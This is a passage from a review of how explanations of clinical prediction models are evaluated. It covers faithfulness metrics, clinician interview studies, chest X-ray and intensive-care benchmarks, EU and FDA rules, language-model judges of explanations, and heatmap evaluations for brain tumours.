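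Suppose researchers insert 100 words, one at a time, and 20 of them change the prediction. The explanations mention 12 of those 20 and 8 of the other 80. The score on the counterfactual test is 12 / 20 = 0.60, and the correlation between changing the prediction and being mentioned is 0.50. If the model repeats its whole input as the explanation, the counterfactual score rises to 1.00, but the explanation gets no credit on the correlational version because it mentions harmless words as often as influential ones. Across the models and prompts that Siegel and colleagues tested, the counterfactual test explained only 9% of the variation in an earlier correlational test, while their simplified correlational version explained 92%.

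The correlation also has a weakness, because it depends on how many of the inserted words matter. If only 20 in 1,000 words change the prediction and the explanations mention the same proportions as before (60% of the influential words and 10% of the others), the correlation falls from 0.50 to 0.22. Siegel and colleagues therefore propose a second score, F-AUROC, based only on those two proportions. It is 0.75 in both cases, where 0.5 is the minimum and 1 is perfect. They ask the model for both brief and detailed explanations when calculating it, so that a model is not penalised for one particular length.

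The proof rules out only scores earned without any link between what the explanation mentions and what affected the prediction. A developer could still train a model whose explanations mention influential words of the kind the test inserts but omit other influences, such as the hospital where an X-ray was taken.

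## What do clinicians need from an explanation?

A reliable metric that is hard to game can still measure something no clinician needs. To find out what clinicians need, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten of them at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. Five were residents. All were familiar with machine-learning tools, so this small group was probably better informed than most hospital staff.

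In their interviews, intensive-care staff had to imagine an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about, and emergency staff a patient who seemed well but whom the software ranked as high risk. The clinicians saw explanations mainly as a way to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which findings led to a prediction, how certain it was and what the model had not taken into account, such as part of the patient's history. They would accept a less accurate model if they understood why it was less accurate.

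### Three tests of an explanation

From these interviews, Tonekaboni and colleagues derived three tests:

- Domain-appropriate representation: the explanation suits the task and leaves out what the clinician already knows or cannot use. Highlighting a patient's age is no help if the follow-up is the same at every age.
- Potential actionability: the explanation informs the next step, such as checking on the patient, ordering a test or choosing a treatment.
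- Consistency: the explanation changes noticeably when the prediction changes, but not when developers merely vary the model's design.

An explanation can score well on faithfulness without being useful to a clinician. In the fictional model, confusion scored better on comprehensiveness than high lactate as a one-finding rationale. But if the patient came to hospital because of confusion, the doctor learns nothing from seeing it listed, whereas a high lactate might prompt a repeat test or a search for infection.

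In *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023) applied the three tests to models built from Australian hospital records. Some models predicted whether an adult on a ward would set off a red-flag alert within eight hours, and others predicted whether a child would be readmitted within 30 days. The researchers used SHAP to explain both boosted trees (many small decision trees added together) and neural networks. For the neural networks, they also used deep Taylor decomposition, which traces a prediction back through the network's layers.

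The results on the first test were mixed. The leading factors for deterioration included blood oxygen and blood pressure, as clinicians would expect, but also length of stay and the number of vital signs staff had recorded, neither of which a doctor can treat.

To test actionability, Brankovic and colleagues checked whether each explanation's top factor matched the vital sign that had set off the alert, according to the hospital's log. They counted only alerts that the model had predicted correctly.

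| Model and explanation method | Top factor matched the logged trigger | Top factor was administrative, such as length of stay |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, SHAP | 48% | 37% |
| Neural network, SHAP | 69% | 13% |
| Neural network, deep Taylor decomposition | 73% | 2.7% |

When the researchers excluded alerts with an administrative top factor, the match rose to between 75% and 80% for every method. The explanations themselves did not improve, since a doctor using the tree model would still see an administrative reason at the top of more than a third of the alerts. A mismatch doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful, because the model may have relied on the length of stay. The comparison measures whether an explanation points to the coming problem, which is closer to what a doctor wants to know.

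The team retrained each model five times to test the consistency of the explanations. SHAP's were fairly stable, and deep Taylor decomposition's were the least stable. For readmission, the methods agreed on the top factor in 55% of cases but on the top two factors in less than 1%.

### Alerts, HIV care and surgery

*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, an interview study by Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), who include several of the same researchers, bears on whether clinicians would mind such disagreements. The interviewers showed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units two explanations of the same correct alert, each listing three factors. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that had set off the alert, while the second method's list left it out.

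The participants were largely untroubled. They would examine the patient anyway, and a senior doctor remarked that different evidence often leads to the same conclusion. Six of the 14 trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. However, every alert in the exercise was correct, so there was a real problem to find even if the listed reasons were wrong. The study did not test false alerts, where the listed reasons could send a doctor looking for something that isn't there.

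Ten participants wanted useful data such as trends in vital signs instead of isolated routine measures, and nine wanted the patient's history and other illnesses taken into account. Seven asked for short, optional explanations, and six wanted to see how certain the prediction was or whether it might be biased. One senior nurse saw little value in listing the length of stay, because staff already know that longer stays bring more complications. The tree model's explanations often listed this kind of factor first.

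Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, studied slower decisions by showing 16 HIV-care staff in South Carolina a mock-up of a tool that predicts viral failure, meaning that treatment no longer controls the virus. The group included physicians, nurse practitioners, pharmacists and social workers. Wu and colleagues conclude that staff want an explanation mainly when the prediction differs from their own judgement. The clearest support comes from one participant, who would open the explanation if the tool rated a patient as high risk and she did not, but probably not if they agreed. This is thin evidence for a general rule, but *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues, 2022) cites separate interviews in which doctors also wanted richer explanations when they disagreed with a prediction.

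The HIV staff also wanted help deciding what to do next. One said that a risk score added little, because the patient's viral load already showed the risk. Another said they would arrange transport if half of a patient's risk came from being unable to travel. Many of the causes they named were social, such as homelessness, lost insurance or rejection by family. A faithful explanation cannot list a cause that the model has no data on, so the tool would have to state separately which factors the model leaves out. Staff also asked how old the data were, since a note about drug use might be years old.

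The largest of these studies, *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (Khan, Adams and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 47 neurosurgeons from 12 countries. It asked about software that outlines structures near the pituitary gland, where a mistake can damage a major artery. Each surgeon saw the same image with five kinds of added information and rated each kind on a five-point satisfaction scale.

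| Added information | Mean satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Map of how certain the model is in each area | 4.18 |
| Percentage certainty for each structure | 4.08 |
| Similarity of the scene to the training images | 3.80 |
| The two most similar training images | 3.68 |
| Saliency map (heatmap) of where the model focused | 3.62 |

The heatmap came last for satisfaction. Surgeons ranked it second last of the five displays by preference, not significantly above the plain outlines with no explanation. One surgeon objected that a heatmap shows where the model is looking but "not whether it's confident". Others noted that it emphasised the obvious boundaries instead of the dangerous areas between structures.

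Khan and colleagues drew the displays by hand to illustrate each idea, so the ratings show what surgeons would like to see, not how well any working method performs. Certainty doesn't explain why a model made a prediction, but the surgeons preferred information about when to rely on the model. Several didn't know how to use a percentage, though. One asked whether 75% certainty was enough to drill next to the carotid artery.

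### Differences by seniority, role and urgency

Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most to junior staff and new users of a tool, and less as users gain experience. This is plausible, but only two participants gave experience as a reason for needing explanations more or less. None of the participants had used the tool at work, so the interviews could not show whether the need fades with experience. In Toronto, a junior doctor said a number carries less weight in a decision if you don't understand exactly what it means.

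Staff priorities in the HIV study differed by role. Staff who prescribed treatment wanted to know what had contributed to a prediction, partly because they were responsible for acting on it. Those who coordinated care were more interested in how the tool would fit into their work. Preferences also varied among people in the same role, and one participant had no interest in how much weight each factor received.

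Urgency affects which kind of explanation is usable. The Toronto clinicians saw some value in being shown similar past patients when working out a diagnosis, but not in intensive care or the emergency department, where time is short. Tonekaboni and colleagues consider counterfactuals unsuitable for intensive care for the same reason. The surgeons thought numbers were more practical during an operation and visual displays better for teaching. Some of the Australian staff saw less need for an explanation of a bed assignment than of a difficult diagnosis. A single score for explanation quality would hide these differences.

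### Is proof of performance enough?

Some researchers doubt that doctors need explanations of individual predictions. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current methods are unlikely to create trust, reveal a model's reasoning or reduce bias when a doctor is deciding about one patient. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an article about a talk by Ghassemi, still recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) similarly cautions against requiring post hoc explanations. A legal duty to explain would in practice require them, because many approved medical devices contain models that nobody can read directly.

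Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on this dispute and found no consensus or trend. A common argument against requiring explanations is that doctors already prescribe drugs such as lithium without fully knowing how they work, because trials show that the drugs are effective. One reply is that a model's results transfer less reliably than a drug's. A model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but it could not grade many of the images taken in a Thai hospital with poor lighting. Blackman and Veerapen answer that doctors can compare their patients with the training data without any explanation of the output. This answers the lighting problem well, and it agrees with Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues, who consider it almost always essential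 to know where the data came from and less essential to know how the algorithm works.

Blackman and Veerapen also argue that requiring explainability can never improve performance, because it only narrows the choice of algorithms. That holds for the best possible algorithm, but Dziugaite and colleagues showed that a narrower choice can produce a more accurate model when data are limited.

A better argument for explanations is that when a doctor and a model disagree about a patient, the model's general accuracy does not show which of them is right. Suppose the fictional alarm sounds for the patient with all three findings, and the doctor suspects that the lactate sample was faulty. The Shapley values rank lactate first, so she might dismiss the alarm. But if she reruns the model with normal lactate, the risk is 0.85 and the alarm still sounds. This example supports the defenders of explanation,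 since she needs information about this patient, but also the critics, since a popular method would have misled her.

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend the field against doubts that its techniques are reliable. Both sides could accept that a poor explanation is no substitute for testing the model. Trials are needed to find out whether good explanations help doctors catch the model's errors, and a later section covers those trials.

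### What the rules require

Article 13 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. This duty does not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The National Law Review lists medical devices among those products. According to the UK Government's *COM 2025 1023 EU MDR EU IVDR Explanatory Memorandum*, a December 2025 proposal to revise the EU's medical-device rules would also amend the AI Act's list of product laws, so the Act's treatment of medical devices could change again.

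In the United States, an explanation can affect whether software counts as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance from January, interprets a law that exempts some software from device regulation. One condition of the exemption is that the software must let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends supporting this review by disclosing the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm. These items describe the software as a whole, and a developer can supply all of them without a feature attribution.

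The National Law Review reports that the FDA also considers how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is. A deterioration alarm may therefore fail the condition no matter how good its explanations are, because staff may have no time to review them. Software that analyses medical images cannot use the exemption, so adding a heatmap to an X-ray classifier does not free it from regulation. Neither the EU's transparency duty nor the FDA's condition sets a minimum score on any explanation metric.

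### Four criteria for medical images

Lago and colleagues at the FDA propose checking explanations of medical images for consistency, plausibility, fidelity (faithfulness) and usefulness, in that order, though their article does not represent the agency's policy. They call a heatmap consistent if it stays similar after small changes to the image, such as a lower radiation dose or a rotation.

A computer can score the first three. One measure, intersection over union, divides the area that two regions share by the total area they cover. If a heatmap's highlighted region and a lesion share 20 square millimetres and together cover 50, the score is 0.40. The same measure can compare heatmaps made before and after a change to the image. When Lago and colleagues varied the dose and rotation of their synthetic mammograms, the heatmaps' consistency scores fluctuated even though the model's accuracy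 stayed stable.

Only medical professionals can judge whether an explanation is useful, so to save their time, they review only explanations that pass these three checks. For example, a useful explanation of a breast-density assessment has to focus on dense tissue and be interpretable to a radiologist. The pass marks depend on the task, so whoever applies the framework sets them.

Checking plausibility before fidelity is a weakness. A heatmap centred on a laterality marker would fail the first check, even if it correctly showed that the model relied on the marker. This order could remove the explanations that expose such flaws and keep those that make a bad model look sensible. It would be safer to check fidelity first and treat a faithful but implausible heatmap as a warning about the model.

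### Which needs have a metric?

For some needs, most notably certainty, the nearest metric scores the prediction instead of the explanation. A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens, so of 200 patients given a risk of 0.90, about 180 should deteriorate. Past records are enough to check this. But calibration is an average, so it does not show whether the next patient is unlike any in the training data. Khan and colleagues point out that a certainty score based on the model's probabilities measures how ambiguous a scene is, not how unfamiliar it is.

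Actionability has no proxy of its own. A program could count how many of the listed factors a doctor can change, but an expert would have to identify those factors, which depend on the patient. Low blood pressure may call for fluids in one patient and rule them out in another.

| What clinicians ask for | Nearest proxy metric | What the metric misses |
|---|---|---|
| The findings behind this prediction | comprehensiveness, sufficiency, infidelity | which of these questions the clinician is asking |
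| Reasons that fit the clinical picture | overlap with an expert's outline; match with a logged trigger | whether the model used those reasons |
| Trends, not only the latest reading | change in output when an earlier reading replaces the latest | whether the trend matters clinically |
| Explanations that stay the same unless something relevant changes | max sensitivity; agreement across retrained models | whether a change in the explanation is justified |
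| Something short enough to read in an emergency | number of features, entropy, effective complexity | how long a clinician takes to understand it |
| How certain the model is | calibration, which scores the prediction | whether this patient is unfamiliar to the model |
| Help in settling a disagreement with the model | a simulated user trained to spot false alarms | whether a clinician could do the same |
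| Information the clinician does not already have | **none** | |
| A reason that changes the next step | **none** | |
| What the model did not consider, and how old its data are | **none** | |
| Grounds for justifying a decision to patients and colleagues | **none** | |

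## Can existing records or language models stand in for clinicians' judgement?

Clinicians want several things from an explanation, and the easiest to score without new ratings is whether its reasons fit the clinical picture, because hospitals already hold many records of expert judgement. Radiologists have outlined disease on X-rays, and intensive-care units use standard scales to grade organ failure. Where no such record exists, researchers can train a program to imitate a clinician's past ratings or have a language model rate the explanation. All these methods estimate plausibility, so a high score does not show that an explanation is faithful.

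### Outlines that radiologists drew once

CheXlocalize is a public benchmark for heatmaps on chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, from an enlarged heart to support devices such as tubes and wires, and their outlines serve as the answer key. Three other radiologists outlined the same images, and their agreement with the key shows how well a radiologist does the task.

The benchmark uses two scores. The hit rate is how often the hottest point of the heatmap falls inside the outline. Intersection over union, the overlap measure described earlier, compares the whole highlighted region with the outline. The researchers tested seven heatmap methods, counting only images where the network had correctly detected the finding, so missed diagnoses did not lower the heatmaps' scores. The best method was generally Grad-CAM, which highlights the areas where a network's later layers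 most raised the output. But its overlap with the outlines was 24.0% lower than the second group of radiologists achieved, and its hit rate was 29.4% lower.

These averages combine very different results. For lung lesions, which are often small, the heatmaps' overlap was 76.2% lower than the radiologists'. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, it was more than twice the radiologists'. This is probably because consolidation has vague edges that radiologists draw differently, not because heatmaps locate it better than radiologists do. If so, the answer key is uncertain.

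The outline shows where the disease is, not where the network found its evidence, so a low score can mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the network relied on something outside the outline. For example, a network might detect a collapsed lung by recognising the drain that doctors insert to treat it.

| What the network used | What the heatmap highlights | Is the heatmap faithful? | Score against the outline of the collapsed lung |
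|---|---|---|---|
| the lung | the lung | yes | high |
| the lung | the drain | no | low |
| the drain | the drain | yes | low |
| the drain | the lung | no | high |

The second and third rows get the same low score, although the fault lies in the explanation in the second row and in the model in the third. The last row is the most dangerous because an unfaithful heatmap hides the model's shortcut and receives the highest score as a result.

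The results for support devices show how hard it is to tell these cases apart. The networks detected the devices almost perfectly (0.969, where 0.5 is guessing), yet the heatmaps' hottest point fell on the device only 35.5% of the time. The networks may have relied on something else, such as signs that the patient was too ill to stand for the X-ray, or the heatmaps may be too coarse to follow a thin wire. Erasing the device from the image and running the network again would help to decide between these explanations. If the predicted probability fell sharply, and erasing a similar patch elsewhere had little effect, the network was using the device and the heatmap failed to show it.

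Outlines are attractive mainly because anyone can reuse them. *MedicalPatchNet* introduces a network designed to make its output explainable through separate patches of the image. The network learned from 223,414 chest X-rays with labels for the findings present but no outlines. The evaluation used the CheXlocalize outlines to compare the network's heatmaps with those of a standard network, so no radiologist had to rate a new heatmap. However, the two sets of heatmaps come from different networks, so a better score could mean either that the new heatmaps are more accurate or that the new network has learned to use more of the diseased area.

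### A classifier that imitates one clinician

Medical text rarely comes with outlines, but clinicians have sometimes rated snippets of it. US hospitals assign standard codes to the diagnoses and procedures of each stay, and Mullenbach and co-workers (2018) built a neural network called CAML that predicts these codes from the discharge summary. For each of 100 codes, four methods each picked a 14-word snippet as the reason for the code, and a clinician marked which snippets were informative.

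Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, wanted to compare a new method with these. They trained 8,922 simple linear models, one for each code, to copy the predictions of a version of CAML, and took their snippets from the words with the largest weights. They trained a classifier on the existing ratings to predict whether the clinician would have found a snippet informative, instead of collecting new ratings.

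The classifier correctly labelled 67.2% of the snippets held out of its training. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random informative snippet above a random uninformative one, was 0.726. Its training data included the clinician's ratings of other snippets for the same patient and code. When Wood-Doughty and colleagues held out all the snippets for a patient together, accuracy fell to 60.6% and the AUC to 0.640. The clinician had rated about 42% of the snippets informative, so always answering "uninformative" would have been correct about 58% of the time.

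The researchers used the classifier to rate new snippets from the same discharge summaries, so the higher figure is more relevant to their study. A hospital rating explanations for new patients should expect the lower one.

Even the version with 67.2% accuracy got the comparison between methods wrong. The table shows how many of 99 snippets from each method counted as informative.

| Method | Clinician | Classifier |
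|---|---|---|
| CAML's attention weights | 54 | 43 |
| Similarity to the code's description | 48 | 40 |
| Another neural network | 46 | 47 |
| Logistic regression | 43 | 49 |

The method that the clinician ranked worst ranks best under the classifier, and the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is −0.8. Four methods are too few for a firm conclusion, and the clinician's scores are partly reconstructed because the record of which method produced which snippet was lost. But the classifier's ranking also has a correlation of −0.8 with the scores that Mullenbach and co-workers originally published.

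The classifier's design may explain part of the reversal. It converts the snippet and the code's description into 200 numbers each, then adds up all 400 with fixed weights. The snippet and the description therefore contribute separately, and the score does not depend on whether they match. If "fever with productive cough" scores higher than "fell on left hip" for a pneumonia code, it must also score higher for a hip-fracture code. This would put the similarity method at a disadvantage, since that method selects its snippet for its match with the code.

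The classifier labelled 65 snippets from the new linear models as informative, and 48 from the improved CAML they imitate. To allow for the classifier's uncertainty, Wood-Doughty and colleagues repeated the count with labels drawn at random from its predicted probabilities. The ranges overlapped, at 39 to 59 for the new models and 34 to 52 for the improved CAML. The researchers conclude that the new explanations are at least as plausible as the network's own. Given the reversal above, a clinician needs to confirm even this modest conclusion.

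### Organ-failure scores as an answer key

Intensive-care records make it possible to score plausibility without outlines or ratings. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied networks that used 48 hours of a patient's measurements and treatments to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days or a stay of more than seven days. The records covered more than 130 variables and came from two large databases, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV.

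Their method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's internal state as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary. Each of the dictionary's 1,280 entries is tied to about three variables and to one or more stretches of time, the "islands" of the title. For example, one entry combines rising creatinine and urea with falling urine output. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled it "Acute Kidney Injury with Oliguria" (low urine output) based on patients in whom it was active. A separate component selects the entries that matter most for each patient's prediction.

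Yeo and colleagues measured faithfulness with the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), replacing the most important readings with the patient's nearest other reading of the same variable. For plausibility they used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), a routine scale that grades six organ systems from 0 (normal) to 4. A creatinine of 2.6 mg/dL gives the kidneys a grade of 2. Every reading with a grade above 0 counts as severe, and the plausibility score is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen severe reading has a higher attribution than a randomly chosen non-severe one. The grades follow from fixed thresholds, so no clinician has to label the readings.

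The fictional patient with high lactate, low blood pressure and confusion shows a weakness of this score. SOFA grades blood pressure and consciousness but not lactate, so even a very high lactate reading would count as normal. The Shapley values rank lactate (0.320) above both blood pressure (0.295) and confusion (0.185), so both comparisons count as wrong and the plausibility score is 0, the worst possible. The drops from removing each finding alone (0.05 for lactate, 0.05 for blood pressure and 0.18 for confusion) give one tie and one correct comparison, for a score of 0.75. Yet both sets of attributions describe the model correctly, and most doctors would consider a high lactate a plausible reason for concern.

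The score also penalises explanations of low risk. In one case from the study, a patient with severe liver damage had a predicted risk of death of only 1.6%. The explanation emphasised that the patient was fully conscious and producing enough urine, which is a sensible account of a low risk. An explanation that highlighted the raised bilirubin would score better against SOFA. Yeo and colleagues call a good score on this measure necessary but not sufficient for plausibility, but it does not seem necessary for the many patients with a low predicted risk.

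### Faithful methods and plausible methods

The next table compares seven explanation methods on two of the five networks in the study. The scores are averages over the three predictions and both databases.

| Method | Faithfulness, pretrained transformer | Plausibility, pretrained transformer | Faithfulness, STraTS | Plausibility, STraTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal islands | **0.076** | 0.589 | 0.016 | 0.536 |
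| TSR (rescaled gradients) | 0.054 | 0.573 | **0.071** | 0.595 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.051 | 0.549 | 0.067 | 0.577 |
| DynaMask (a learned mask) | 0.032 | 0.503 | 0.034 | 0.494 |
| WinIT (removal over time windows) | 0.030 | **0.611** | 0.032 | **0.621** |
| Attention | 0.019 | 0.539 | 0.016 | 0.551 |
| TimeSHAP (Shapley values for sequences) | 0.011 | 0.517 | 0.029 | 0.513 |
| Random | 0.003 | 0.502 | 0.007 | 0.502 |

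On both networks, WinIT ranks first for plausibility but only fourth or fifth for faithfulness. DynaMask ranks in the upper half for faithfulness but last of the seven methods for plausibility. Without the random baseline, the rank correlation between the two scores is 0.46 for the transformer and 0.34 for STraTS. A hospital that chose a method by its SOFA score would therefore often miss the most faithful one.

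The gap can be much wider on a single task. When a transformer without pretraining predicted long stays in MIMIC-IV, the temporal islands were about as faithful as the best other method (0.032 against 0.033). Their plausibility was 0.312, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so they tended to give more credit to readings that SOFA does not count as severe. As with the X-ray outlines, the score cannot show whether the explanation is at fault or the network really does predict the length of a stay from such readings.

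The faithfulness ranking is also uncertain because it depends on how the test alters the readings. The temporal islands had the highest AOPC on four of the five networks when the test substituted the patient's nearest reading, on two when it deleted readings, and on one when it substituted the median.

Neither score depends much on what makes the dictionary readable. In the full version for predicting death, 91.9% of entries drew at least two of their main variables from the same organ system. Without the training penalty that encourages this, the share fell to 36.9%, and entries mixed variables such as platelets, fibrinogen and bilirubin. Yet faithfulness rose from 0.149 to 0.184, and plausibility fell only from 0.756 to 0.734. In another version, Yeo and colleagues removed the time windows, so entries no longer showed when a problem occurred, and plausibility rose to 0.777.

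### A language model and four clinicians

To judge whole explanations, Yeo and colleagues used two language models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played an intensive-care physician and explained each patient's risk of death in under 150 words. It wrote one text from the five most important dictionary entries, including their labels, and another from the 75 readings that a standard attribution method ranked highest. In both cases it also saw the predicted risk and the full table of the patient's measurements. GPT-4o then compared the two texts on three questions:

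- Which text better identifies clinical concepts instead of listing separate abnormalities?
- Which would be more useful for deciding what to do next?
- Which represents its source analysis more faithfully?

In the last question, "faithfully" has a narrower meaning than elsewhere in the study. It means that the text matches the list of entries or readings that Claude received, whether or not that list matches the network.

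The researchers took some sensible precautions. The language model used as the judge came from a different company than the one that wrote the texts, since models may rate their own writing more highly. The judge answered each question separately, received the texts in random order and was not told their source for the first two questions. Four specialists with at least ten years' experience answered the same questions about the same 50 patients, with integrated gradients as the standard method.

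| Question | Clinicians' majority (islands / gradients / tie) | GPT-4o (islands / gradients / tie) | Agreement among clinicians (Fleiss' kappa) | Clinicians with GPT-4o (mean Cohen's kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 39 / 4 / 7 | 33 / 15 / 2 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Usefulness for next steps | 23 / 9 / 18 | 32 / 18 / 0 | 0.18 | −0.01 |
| Faithfulness to the source | 4 / 4 / 42 | 15 / 11 / 24 | −0.06 | 0.08 |

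On the first two questions, the clinicians and GPT-4o both preferred the temporal islands overall. On individual patients, GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians was close to chance, and the clinicians' agreement with one another was barely higher.

These results are compatible. If two raters each prefer the first text for 80% of patients, but their exceptions are unrelated, they will give the same answer for 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of patients. That is the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is 0, even though both raters prefer the first text overall.

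Yeo and colleagues attribute the low kappas partly to ties. One clinician called 45 of the 50 faithfulness comparisons a tie, while another never used that option. They also report that, on the question about concepts, two clinicians who both chose a side agreed 68% of the time. However, chance alone would produce roughly 64% agreement, given how often each clinician favoured the temporal islands. Differences in the use of ties therefore explain little of the disagreement on this question.

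A majority of 39 to 4 is still far too lopsided to be luck, so the clinicians did generally prefer the concept-based texts, and GPT-4o predicted the direction of that preference. A developer could reasonably use such a judge to choose between two formats before paying for a study with clinicians. Using it to decide which of two explanations is better for a particular patient would be a mistake, although the clinicians disagreed with each other, so there may be no settled answer.

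How well a language model agrees with people probably depends a great deal on the kind of question. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people far better in the medical-advice study by Limpijankit and colleagues, where it only had to check whether a text contained a particular detail or suggestion. A language model judging explanations would likely be more reliable on similar questions, such as whether the text mentions a reading that was missing from the attributions.

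The four clinicians also rated 30 of the dictionary labels on a five-point scale. Their average ratings were high, from 4.07 to 4.40, but agreement between pairs of raters was again modest (weighted kappas of 0.11 to 0.47). A common objection was that a label named a specific cause the data could not support. For example, one entry was called "Cardiogenic Shock", although its variables could not distinguish shock caused by the heart from other kinds.

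### How much of the preference came from the labels?

Much of the advantage came from the labels. Yeo and colleagues removed the labels and their descriptions, leaving the variables, time windows and weights, and had GPT-4o repeat the concept comparison.

| What the writer received | Islands preferred | Integrated gradients preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islands with labels; gradients as a list of readings | 33 | 15 | 2 |
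| Islands without labels; gradients as a list of readings | 24 | 23 | 3 |
| Islands without labels but with a summary of how each entry behaves across patients; gradients as a list of readings | 31 | 19 | 0 |
| Islands with labels; gradients after a language model had grouped the readings into concepts | 11 | 39 | 0 |

Without labels, the preference disappeared. When the standard method also received help from a language model, it won easily. The judge seems to have favored whichever source had the best clinical wording, and that wording came from Claude, not the network.

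Yeo and colleagues reply that the labels are not merely decorative, because each one describes an entry that the method reuses across patients with fixed variables, so a reader can check it against other cases. Claude wrote the summaries that beat them afresh for each patient, with no restrictions on wording. This is a good reason to value the dictionary, and the third row of the table gives it some support. But the judge was never asked about this property, and the clinicians did not repeat any of these controls.

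### Why a fluent but unfaithful explanation can win

A language model given a patient's full record can explain almost any prediction without information about how the network made it. If the predicted risk is high and the table shows low blood pressure, low urine output and a ventilator, the language model can write a convincing account of organ failure from medical knowledge alone, and the attributions may affect only what that account emphasizes.

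The problem is illustrated by two texts from the study about a patient with a predicted risk of death of 64.6%, one based on attention weights and the other on temporal islands. Both mention a low temperature, poor urine output, impaired consciousness, mechanical ventilation and amiodarone, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms. The two methods may have found the same causes, or Claude may have taken the main problems from the record each time. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that the writer can use medical knowledge to produce fluent explanations from any source, and that they did not directly measure how far the temporal islands limit this.

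The judge also cannot check whether a text fits the network on the first two questions, because it sees only the patient's data and the two texts. It can check only whether a text fits the patient. For the fictional patient, one text might say that high lactate and low blood pressure indicate shock, and that confusion suggests the brain is getting too little blood. Another might say that the risk would fall to 0.72 without confusion but would barely change if either of the other findings were normal. A doctor or a language model would probably prefer the first text because its medical reasoning is better, even though the second accurately reports the network's behaviour.

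A faithful text scores worst when the model is flawed. Suppose a COVID-19 detector responded to the laterality marker. If one text reported this and another described hazy areas in the lower lungs, a judge asked which was more useful for treating the patient would be right to choose the second.

Researchers could measure this effect by giving the writer the correct record along with randomly chosen readings or the dictionary entries selected for a different patient. If the judge preferred the resulting texts about as often as the genuine ones, its preference would provide no evidence about the explanation method. The same control would work with clinicians as judges, who also cannot see inside the network.

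## Do good scores mean explanations that clinicians value and decide better with?

Developers use proxy metrics in the hope that explanations with better scores lead to better decisions about patients. This usually requires that clinicians give better ratings to explanations with better scores, and that explanations with better ratings improve their decisions. A metric might also predict decisions directly, whatever clinicians think of the explanation. Most studies test only one of these two links, and evidence for one does not establish the other.

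### Five criteria and 16 heatmap methods

Jin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, studied explanations for a network that grades gliomas, a type of brain tumour. Thirty neurosurgeons took part in a survey that showed brain scans with the network's prediction and a heatmap, and asked for ratings of the heatmap. From the survey, interviews with five of the surgeons and earlier research, Jin and colleagues drew up five criteria:

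- Understandability: a clinician can read the explanation without technical knowledge.
- Clinical relevance: the explanation supports the way doctors reason about a case.
- Truthfulness: the explanation is faithful to the model.
- Informative plausibility: the explanation looks reasonable when the model is right and unreasonable when it is wrong.
- Computational efficiency: the explanation arrives within the time a clinician can wait.

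An explanation has to pass the truthfulness test before anyone checks its plausibility, though Lago and colleagues propose the reverse order.

Jin and colleagues applied the criteria to 16 heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM, LIME and integrated gradients, on two tasks. The first was to tell lower-grade from high-grade gliomas using four types of MRI scan, and the second was to detect a torn meniscus, a pad of cartilage in the knee, from three views. For each task they trained five networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The tumour networks were right 89% of the time on average, and the knee networks scored 0.79 on a measure where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

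The surgeons easily understood what a heatmap was, but it only partly met the second criterion because it showed them where to look without describing what was abnormal there. One surgeon wondered why those spots mattered. Most methods took seconds, but estimating Shapley values by sampling took about 37 minutes per tumour.

The researchers tested truthfulness in three ways. One was a perturbation test, in which they removed the parts of each scan that the heatmap marked as most important, step by step, and recorded how quickly the network's performance fell. They compared this with the result for a randomly shuffled copy of the same heatmap, so a score of 0 means no better than chance. The best methods scored about 0.5 on the tumour scans, but every method scored about 0 on the knee scans.

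They also checked whether each heatmap put the most weight on the scan types that the network relied on most. They measured this reliance by blanking out whole scan types and calculating each one's Shapley value for the network's performance. The rank correlation between these values and the heatmaps' weights ranged from 0.46 to 0.72 on the tumours, but from −0.52 to 0.35 on the knees.

The last test used synthetic tumours and a network that relied on only one of the four scan types. On average, every method placed less than half of its highlighting for that scan inside the tumour.

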